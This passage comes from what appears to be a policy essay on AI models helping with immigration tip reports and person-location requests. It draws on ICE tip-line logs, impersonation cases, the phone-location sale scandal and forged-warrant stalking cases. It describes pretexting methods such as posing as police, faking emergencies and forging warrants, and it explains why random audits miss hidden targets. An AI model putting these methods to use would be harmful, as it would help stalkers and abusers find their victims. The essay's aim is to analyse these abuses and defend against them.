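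Better evidence comes from VOICE, a hotline ICE opened in 2017 for victims of crimes by immigrants. More than one in five users treated it as a tip line instead, according to BuzzFeed News. Splinter's *This Is What It Looks Like* uses the call logs to describe the first two weeks in detail. Staff matched a criminal suspect mentioned by the caller to someone in DHS's database in 66 calls, but found no record of the person reported in 137 others. A missing record proves little, because the person could be a citizen or someone the government had never encountered. But it means that in most of those cases, ICE had only the caller's word to start from.

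### The case for helping

Reporting a suspected violation to the government is lawful, and people don't need to be certain to make a report. ICE employees decide what to do with it, and ICE told callers in a 2014 recording that not every tip leads to action. The argument for deference is easier to accept here than in request A because the assistant would only help someone talk to an agency and wouldn't find anyone for it.

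Some tips are clearly worth making. ICE says callers helped it break up a Texas smuggling ring that was holding migrants for ransom and arrest a violent gang member in Maryland. ICE chose these examples, but there is no reason to doubt that such calls happen. Splinter spoke to a California woman who had called VOICE because, she said, her undocumented husband had molested her 11-year-old daughter. An assistant that refused to discuss the tip line would turn away people like her, as well as immigrants who want to report a trafficker.

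DHS has encouraged people to report abusive former partners, and Florida's attorney general said that a tip from one victim had put her ex in line for deportation, according to Marcus. Some victims will surely be safer as a result, but abusers can call the same telephone number to report their victims.

The tipster also makes some of the decisions, by choosing whom ICE looks at. Agents who visit may arrest other people they find there, a practice the Trump administration has revived, so a mistaken tip about one tenant could lead to the arrest of another. As the record of database errors shows, an agency's checks don't reliably clear people who should never have come to its attention.

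### Retaliation

The VOICE logs contain many personal disputes that weren't about immigration law. Callers reported an ex-wife, a mother-in-law, and a woman who wouldn't let a grandmother see her granddaughter. Someone complained about an employee of a ballroom dance studio who was allegedly planning to open her own studio and take the customers. One man reported his wife, who had accused him of domestic violence. Some of these callers may have been right that the person had broken the law, and even an abuser's accusation of marriage fraud could be true.

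The Tahirih Justice Center (2022), which represents survivors of gender-based violence, describes deportation as a common threat in abusive relationships. One client's husband planted drugs in her car and then broke her tail light so that the police would pull her over. In 2020, 6,689 people who contacted the National Domestic Violence Hotline raised concerns about immigration status, according to ILRC (2023), an immigrant rights group. That figure does not measure how many partners actually called ICE.

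ILRC also warns that employers and landlords will use the form against workers and tenants who complain, but gives no figures. DHS takes the possibility seriously, and its guidance describes a "landlord" who reports his undocumented "tenants" and may actually be a human trafficker.

Congress has tried to protect some of these victims. Under section 1367, the government can't find certain survivors deportable using information that comes solely from the person who abused or trafficked them. Tahirih argues that an anonymous form makes this unworkable, since ICE can't tell whether a tip comes from an abuser. It also says that ICE breaks the law whenever it investigates such a tip. That probably overstates it, because once an analyst has confirmed the tip in government records, the information no longer comes solely from the abuser. But this also weakens the protection, since an abuser only has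 to get ICE to check those records.

Reporting can also expose the caller. ICE left a spreadsheet of VOICE calls on its website showing callers' telephone numbers and other details. The California woman, who had understood that her call was private, told Splinter she feared for her safety if her husband found out.

### Does fear of deportation keep victims from the police?

For the 2013 report *Insecure Communities*, Nik Theodore surveyed 2,004 Latinos in four large counties. Forty-four percent said they would be less likely to contact the police after a crime because they feared questions about their own or other people's immigration status. The share was 70 percent among undocumented respondents. Among those born in the United States, it was still 28 percent, perhaps because they had relatives to protect.

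Survey answers don't always match what people do after a crime, so Felipe Gonçalves, Elisa Jácome and Emily Weisburst studied victims' behavior in *Immigration Enforcement and Public Safety* (2024). They examined Secure Communities, a program that checked the fingerprints of everyone booked into a local jail against immigration records. The program reached counties at different times, so they could compare counties that had it with those that didn't yet. After it arrived, Hispanic victims were about 30 percent less likely to report a crime to the police, and Hispanic residents were about 16 percent more likely to become victims. The total number of crimes reported to the police hardly changed, so police statistics alone wouldn't have shown either effect.

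Both studies concern cooperation between police and immigration authorities, and neither measures the effect of private tips, so the 30 percent drop can't be attributed to reports from neighbors. But private tips could easily have a similar effect. A woman whose landlord has threatened to call ICE has a reason not to report him for breaking in, whatever the local police's policy on immigration. Opponents of Missouri's bounty bill said it was spreading fear while it was still in committee, according to Jimenez and Clarke in *Missouri bill would offer $1,000 to help turn in undocumented immigrants*. An assistant used by millions of people could add to that fear if it made reporting someone on a hunch effortless.

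### False reports and threats

Knowingly giving false information to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, but making an honest mistake is not, even a careless one. ICE's form includes a warning about false information, but ILRC complains that the warning comes at the end, where it is easy to miss, and that the form provides no way to hold people accountable if they lie anonymously. The law therefore mostly deters people who give their names.

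Threatening to report someone can be illegal even if the report would be true. Federal law treats demanding money or anything else of value for not reporting a federal violation as blackmail. California's extortion statute expressly covers threats to report a person's immigration status, and the state also forbids landlords to report tenants in order to harass them or drive them out. An employer who uses the threat to keep someone working may be guilty of forced labor.

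People who help an employer retaliate can be liable too. In *Arias v. Raimondo* (2017), a dairy worker had sued his employer over unpaid overtime and other violations. The employer's lawyer contacted ICE and tried to have the worker arrested at his deposition. A federal appeals court held that the worker could sue the lawyer for retaliation, although the lawyer had never employed him. The decision doesn't address software, and an assistant that drafted such a message without knowing about the lawsuit would be in a very different position. But if the employer has mentioned the lawsuit, the assistant should not write to ICE on the employer's behalf.

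### Four requests for help

The arguments apply quite differently depending on what the person wants from the assistant.

| Request | Lawful, and ICE decides | Weak grounds | Retaliation | Fear among victims | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tip line's number | Strong | Irrelevant, since it names nobody | Possible, but refusing prevents nothing | Negligible | Give it |
| Wording a report from direct knowledge | Strong | Weak if the report states its grounds | Strong if the two are in a dispute | Small for one report | Usually help |
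| A named neighbor's status and address | Weak, since ICE can search for itself | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Decline |
| A list of suspects | Very weak | Strongest | Weaker, since most are strangers | Strong | Decline |

ICE publishes its tip line number on its website, so an assistant that withheld it would only appear to take sides. The assistant can also explain what the line is for and that tips may not be anonymous in practice.

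Wording a report is the hardest of the four. Suppose a woman says that the man upstairs told her last month that he had overstayed his visa, and she wants help writing the report. The consequences could be severe if he has children in school, and some people would decline to help for that reason. But she already knows everything that would go into the report and could write it herself in five minutes, so the assistant adds very little to the chance of an arrest. It can, however, make the report more accurate. It should record what he said and when, leave out her assumptions, and not make her sound more certain than she is.

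An honest draft may also change someone's mind. One of Palmer's callers, who said she taught kindergarten, wanted to report a pupil's parents after looking them up in the school's files. She had learned only that they were born in Central America, which is not evidence of their immigration status. When Palmer read his notes back to her, she protested that he was making it sound terrible. An assistant should decline to draft that report, because its only grounds are a birthplace and it uses records that the family gave the school for another purpose. It should also decline if the woman downstairs mentions that the man has just complained to the police about her.

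A request to find out a named neighbor's immigration status is easier to refuse. No public register lists it, and the immigration courts' online case search requires a government-assigned number. The assistant would have to infer the man's status from his name, birthplace or social media posts, which are poor evidence, and its answer would make them look more convincing. ICE's analysts can check real records, so the search would add little to a tip. It would be much more useful to someone who wanted to threaten the man. Asking for his address raises further doubt about the request, because people usually know where their neighbors live.

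Software can produce a list of suspects quickly, but the list is still made of guesses. If someone asked an assistant to pick out 1,000 likely undocumented residents from public records, using a cue as accurate as the one in the illustration, about 750 would be in the country legally. At half an hour a tip, ICE would spend 500 hours checking the list, which would cost more than $42,000 by its own figure for analysts' pay. Even someone who cares only about immigration enforcement should object to that. For the 750, the best outcome is that an analyst clears them and they never learn that anyone reported them.

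## How can an assistant check a requester's claim and limit the help it gives?

The case for helping with request C depends on the requester really being a debt collector. An assistant usually sees only text, and anyone can type that they work for a collection firm, a bondsman or ICE.

### People who pose as enforcers

Some people pretend to be immigration agents even in person, where the pretense is harder to keep up. The Independent reported that in 2025 the FBI urged immigration agents to identify themselves properly after a series of violent crimes by people pretending to be from ICE. In one case, three men in black vests entered a New York restaurant and said they were ICE agents. One worker believed them and surrendered, and they kicked him to the ground and tied him up, according to a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025).

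Other impostors want a particular person. Deputies in Florida accused a woman of posing as an ICE agent to kidnap her former boyfriend's wife (FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida woman poses as ICE agent, kidnaps ex-boyfriend's wife from her job*). The wife escaped, and realized who the "agent" was only after describing her to her husband, who already had an injunction against the woman. An impostor could probably fool a chatbot too, since one in North Dakota fooled jail staff in person. He said he was an ICE officer and walked an inmate out of the jail, and the staff found out when the real officer arrived (NewsNation's *ICE officer impersonations spike in wake of immigration crackdown*).

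Real enforcers also lie about who they are. According to the Justice Department, Colorado bounty hunter Matthew Marre told four phone companies that he was a police officer trying to save suicidal people, but he was using the phone locations to find bail fugitives. Motherboard reported that a debt collector named John Edens posed as a US marshal and told T-Mobile that a gang had abducted a child, when he wanted to find a vehicle to repossess.

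A debt can also be a cover story. In 2020, a group working for Iranian intelligence asked a private investigator about surveillance in New York. They said they were looking for someone from Dubai who had fled to avoid repaying debts, according to Boise State Public Radio (2021). Their request looked much like request C. They were actually looking for Masih Alinejad, a journalist and critic of the Iranian government, and US prosecutors say they planned to kidnap her. The group obtained days' worth of surveillance of her Brooklyn home, according to the Justice Department.

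These cases don't show how common false claims are. Most people who say they collect debts probably do, so a check has to catch the few dangerous liars without refusing everyone else.

### The sale of phone locations

Phone companies faced a similar problem when they sold their customers' locations, and they handled it badly. T-Mobile sold access to two wholesalers, which resold it to firms offering services such as roadside assistance. In all, 75 companies got access, including the wholesalers, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies. Each firm described what it wanted the data for, and T-Mobile gave each approved use an ID number for the firm to include with every request. Each firm was also supposed to get customers' consent, but T-Mobile did not itself check that they had.

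The ID number showed only that T-Mobile had once approved the firm for some purpose. LocateUrCell, which was approved to help people find their lost phones, used the same ID number to track people without their consent for bail bond companies. T-Mobile could not tell the two kinds of request apart in its own records, and it learned of the misuse from a third party in 2017.

Another company, Securus, had approval for a service that handled prisoners' collect calls. It used that approval to run a phone-finding service for law enforcement. An officer entered a phone number, uploaded a document and ticked a box certifying that the document authorized the search. The system immediately returned the phone's location, whatever the document was. Cory Hutcheson, a Missouri sheriff, uploaded his health insurance policy, his car insurance policy and pages of training material. He made thousands of requests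 and located hundreds of people without valid authority.

In 2019, a reporter paid a bounty hunter to locate a phone, and the investigation exposed a third company, MicroBilt. Motherboard's *Hundreds of Bounty Hunters Had Access to* (2019) then described another seller, CerCareOne, which often showed bounty hunters a phone's approximate position on a map. T-Mobile closed its program in February 2019, 275 days after The New York Times first reported on Securus.

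In 2024, the FCC fined AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint nearly $200 million, including $80.08 million for T-Mobile. The carriers challenged the fines in three appeals courts. AT&T won in one because the judges thought it had a right to a jury trial, while the other two courts ruled for the FCC, according to EPIC's *Multiple Courts Confirm* (2025). On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court resolved the split 8–1 in the FCC's favor (TV Technology's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Levy Fines*). T-Mobile and Sprint, which merged in 2020, had a separate petition that the justices were due to discuss on December 4.

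The appeals court's decision in *Sprint Corporation v. FCC* (2025) is more useful to an AI company than the Supreme Court case, which was about how the FCC imposes fines. Judge Florence Pan upheld the FCC's finding that the carriers had relied on "the honor system". Their contracts required consent and allowed audits, but the carriers had no effective way to tell legitimate requests from illegitimate ones. Sprint apparently never audited the program before 2018, and T-Mobile's two risk assessments missed the abuses. The legal duty in that case applies to phone carriers, not AI companies, but an AI company that relies on its customers' promises could fail in the same way.

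### Four ways to check a claim

An assistant can ask why someone wants an address, which an honest user can answer in perhaps a minute. The answer proves very little about who they are, but it can change what the assistant should do, for example if the "debt" turns out to be an immigration fine. It also gives the assistant details to test. A real recovery agent should know which court the woman failed to appear in and when the bondsman's deadline is. However, a liar can look these details up or ask another assistant to invent a convincing story.

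An assistant should be especially careful when someone claims an emergency. Marre and Edens each invented one, presumably because phone companies answer emergency requests faster and with fewer questions. If someone says a child is in danger, the assistant should tell them to call the police, who can ask a phone company for a location without waiting for a judge. An honest requester loses little this way, because the police can get much better information than an assistant can find on the web.

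A license or case number that appears in an official register proves that the license or case exists, but not that the user is the person named in the register. An impostor can copy a valid number from a public register, and a violent former partner may know the number of a criminal case because he is the defendant or a witness in it. A better check is to send a code to the phone number or email address on the license record, so that a copied number isn't enough.

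This check could have caught two former police officers in California, accused by the authorities of kidnapping a woman while trying to find her boyfriend, a bail fugitive. They had not completed the requirements for the job, according to Mahoning Matters. But a genuine professional can also search for someone for a private reason. A woman told Denver7, a Colorado television station, that a bounty hunter named Wagner had impersonated a police officer to get into her apartment complex and find her. Wagner later received a five-year sentence under a plea deal, and the prosecutor said it was his fifth felony conviction. Denver7 found that loose regulation let people with criminal records do this work in Colorado. Requiring a license would therefore be a weaker safeguard there than in California, and it would shut out honest agents in places that don't issue licenses.

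A genuine judge's order is the strongest evidence of authority, but it can be forged. In 2023, Robert Glauner forged search warrants in a North Carolina judge's name for the phone records of a woman who had rejected him, and Verizon gave him the records. He then drove from Albuquerque to Raleigh and had a knife and rope when police arrested him there, according to the Justice Department's *Albuquerque Man Sentenced for Threatening and Stalking a Raleigh Woman*.

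The forgery was poor. It lacked a form that the state requires, named an officer who didn't exist, and came from a Proton Mail account that anyone could have opened, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out. An assistant could easily notice some of these problems, and it would not mistake Hutcheson's car insurance for a warrant. But it might accept a better forgery, which a language model could help someone write. A criminal who has broken into a police email account can also send a false warrant from the right address. The only safe check is to confirm the document with the court, using contact details that didn't come from the document.

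Requiring a court order would also exclude many honest enforcers. The collector in request C has no order unless his client has already sued. ICE's own officers issue its administrative warrants, so there may be no court that can confirm them.

Vetting a firm once, before it gets access, is more practical than asking an assistant to investigate every user. As the operator, the firm can confirm who its employees are, require a case number for each search, and keep a log. In 404 Media's *Verizon Gave Phone Data to Armed Stalker Who Posed as Cop*, Matt Donahue said the Glauner case showed the importance of making every request "documented and auditable". Donahue's company sells this kind of checking, but he is right that investigators need a record to find misuse.

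The main drawbacks of vetting are paperwork and delay, which are hardest on a recovery agent who works alone. Vetting also can't prove that each search is legitimate. Hutcheson was a real sheriff, and Securus and LocateUrCell had real approval. So someone independent has to compare individual searches with the purpose the AI company approved.

An AI company has an advantage over T-Mobile because a request to an assistant often reveals its purpose, whereas the requests T-Mobile received looked identical. If a product for finding lost phones starts sending requests about where a particular woman sleeps, the AI company can notice, provided it keeps and reviews some of its customers' requests. It can't monitor requests to a model that a customer has downloaded, and some honest customers will dislike the monitoring.

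All these checks will stop some honest people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people say they are recovery agents and 20 of them are lying. A check that stops 16 of the liars but also turns away 5 percent of the honest agents would exclude 49 real agents, or about three for every liar it stops. That seems worth it if the liars want to find people in order to hurt them, especially if the honest agents can appeal or use another service. It would not be worth it for a question about how bail works.

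According to Motherboard, AT&T told a senator that it wouldn't disclose more about how it checks police requests because it didn't want to give criminals a "blueprint". An AI company could reasonably keep some details secret for the same reason. But then outsiders can't tell whether the checks work, so the company should let an independent auditor try to get past them.

### Between full help and refusal

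An assistant doesn't have to know whether a claim is true if its answer would do little harm either way. It can explain how a bondsman asks for more time, how a collector can have court papers delivered, or which officers may carry out an administrative warrant.

Drafting a letter is also fairly safe, because the user needs an address before he can send it. In request C, the assistant could write a letter for the user to send to the man's last known address. The letter would identify the firm, describe the debt accurately and explain how to dispute it. A scammer could use the same letter to collect a debt that doesn't exist, so the assistant shouldn't invent a license number, a court case or a deadline to make the letter more persuasive.

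Passing on a message without revealing an address takes more care. If the assistant can search for contact details and send email, it could write to the woman in request B while keeping her email address from the recovery agent. The message should ask her to call the court rather than the agent, and to look up the court's number herself. The court can tell her whether she missed a date, and if the agent is really a violent former partner, she won't have revealed her location by replying to him.

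The system also should not show the agent whether the message arrived. A delivery receipt could confirm that an account belongs to her, and an automatic reply might mention her new employer. Even with these limits, the assistant would have searched for her without her knowledge, and the message could frighten her. Having a court or a lawyer pass on the message would be simpler and usually better.

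Organizing records the user already holds can be risky, because a timeline can reveal an address. If a user claims to be a bail recovery agent looking for a woman, having her bond application is some evidence for the claim, since a stranger would rarely have it. But a former husband might also have many pages of records about her, including leases, tax forms and her sister's address. For an unverified user, the assistant could list the documents by date and flag contradictions without working out where she probably lives now.

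The most helpful of the limited responses is to do the search but send the result only to a vetted human reviewer. The reviewer checks that the case is real and that the user is assigned to it, then decides whether to release the address. This review could stop a contractor's employee who adds an ex-girlfriend to the firm's caseload, but only if the reviewer can refuse without risking their job. A deputy who reported to Hutcheson, for example, might not have felt able to challenge him.

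### The same request in different products

A public chatbot has the least reason to trust a stranger's claim. The earlier conclusion that an assistant should eventually help with an address check in request C depends on the collector telling the truth. A public chatbot can't safely assume that he is, so it should help only with the letter and general advice. A real collector loses little, since his firm probably already pays for a tracing service.

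A product built for licensed debt collectors can do more, because the operator knows which firm is asking and can link each search to an account. It should be limited to debt collection, though. An employee who used it for request A would be using approval for one purpose to pursue another, as LocateUrCell did. The operator would need to block the search and ask why he tried it.

Whoever writes the instructions for an agent that processes thousands of names is making a policy. A person can decide whether to search relatives' social media accounts one debtor at a time, but a single line in an agent's instructions may apply that decision to 50,000 families. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which cases the agent may search, which it must drop and which it must send to a person.

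Large batches also make it easy to hide a name. Suppose a contractor's employee adds ten personal targets to a list of 50,000. If an auditor checks 500 names at random, the chance of finding any of the ten is less than 10 percent. Software that compares the whole batch with the list ICE supplied will find all ten in seconds. That comparison wouldn't catch an ICE officer who put his former wife on the original list, so someone also needs to check that each name is tied to a genuine case.

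| | Public chatbot | Licensed collector's product | Agent with thousands of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request A: man with a removal order | Explain the law. Don't search for him | Decline, because the search is outside the approved purpose | Don't trace the whole list by default. Look for errors and pending claims, and send any case with strong reasons for a search to a reviewer |
| Request B: woman who missed court | Draft a message asking her to call the court | Decline, unless the operator has separate approval for bail recovery | Send reminders with new court dates. Leave any decision to search for someone to a person |
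| Request C: man who owes $1,800 | Draft a letter to his last known address | Try a letter, then run a logged address check | Drop debts that are very small or past their time limit. Try letters first, then run basic address checks on the rest |

In the first row, verifying the requester's claims wouldn't be enough to justify a search. A vetting system can establish that she works for ICE's contractor and that the man is on ICE's list, but not that finding him would do more good than harm, which was the reason for declining. A reviewer with the full case file can better judge that, and should also confirm that the AI company's rules allow the search.

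### Will they find the person anyway?

A common objection is that refusing accomplishes nothing. If an assistant won't find the man in request C, the collector can buy his address from a data broker, which may ask fewer questions.

This is often right for professional enforcers. They already have accounts with data companies, and a contractor with a list of 50,000 names will not give up after one refusal, so an AI company that refuses such work shouldn't claim to have protected the people on the list.

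The objection is weaker when the requester has no such account. A man angry with his former wife may not compare people-search sites, pay for a report and work out which of several addresses is current. Some men will, but an assistant that does all of this for free in seconds removes several chances to stop. This supports stricter limits in a public chatbot than in a vetted product.

The phone location scandal provides some evidence that cutting off a source of data has an effect. According to Motherboard's *bounty Hunters* page, apparent scammers began selling fake "phone pings" to private investigators after the carriers stopped selling the data. If real locations had still been as easy to buy, investigators would have had little reason to pay for fakes. But this doesn't show how many searches failed, and some investigators may have found the same people in other ways.

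Refusal can also push liars toward methods that leave more evidence. A broker may have a payment record and a signed statement of purpose, and someone who forges a warrant commits a serious crime. But these records don't always help in time. Verizon had Glauner's fake warrants, but police didn't stop him until he had reached Raleigh. Motherboard reported that Edens's target learned Edens had her location data only because another skip tracer told her.

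A helper is still responsible even if somebody else would have helped. If one investigator had refused to watch Alinejad, the Iranian group could have called another, but nobody would accept that as an excuse from an investigator who knew what the group was planning. An investigator who believed the story about the debt would have a better excuse, but how good it is depends on how hard he tried to check the story.
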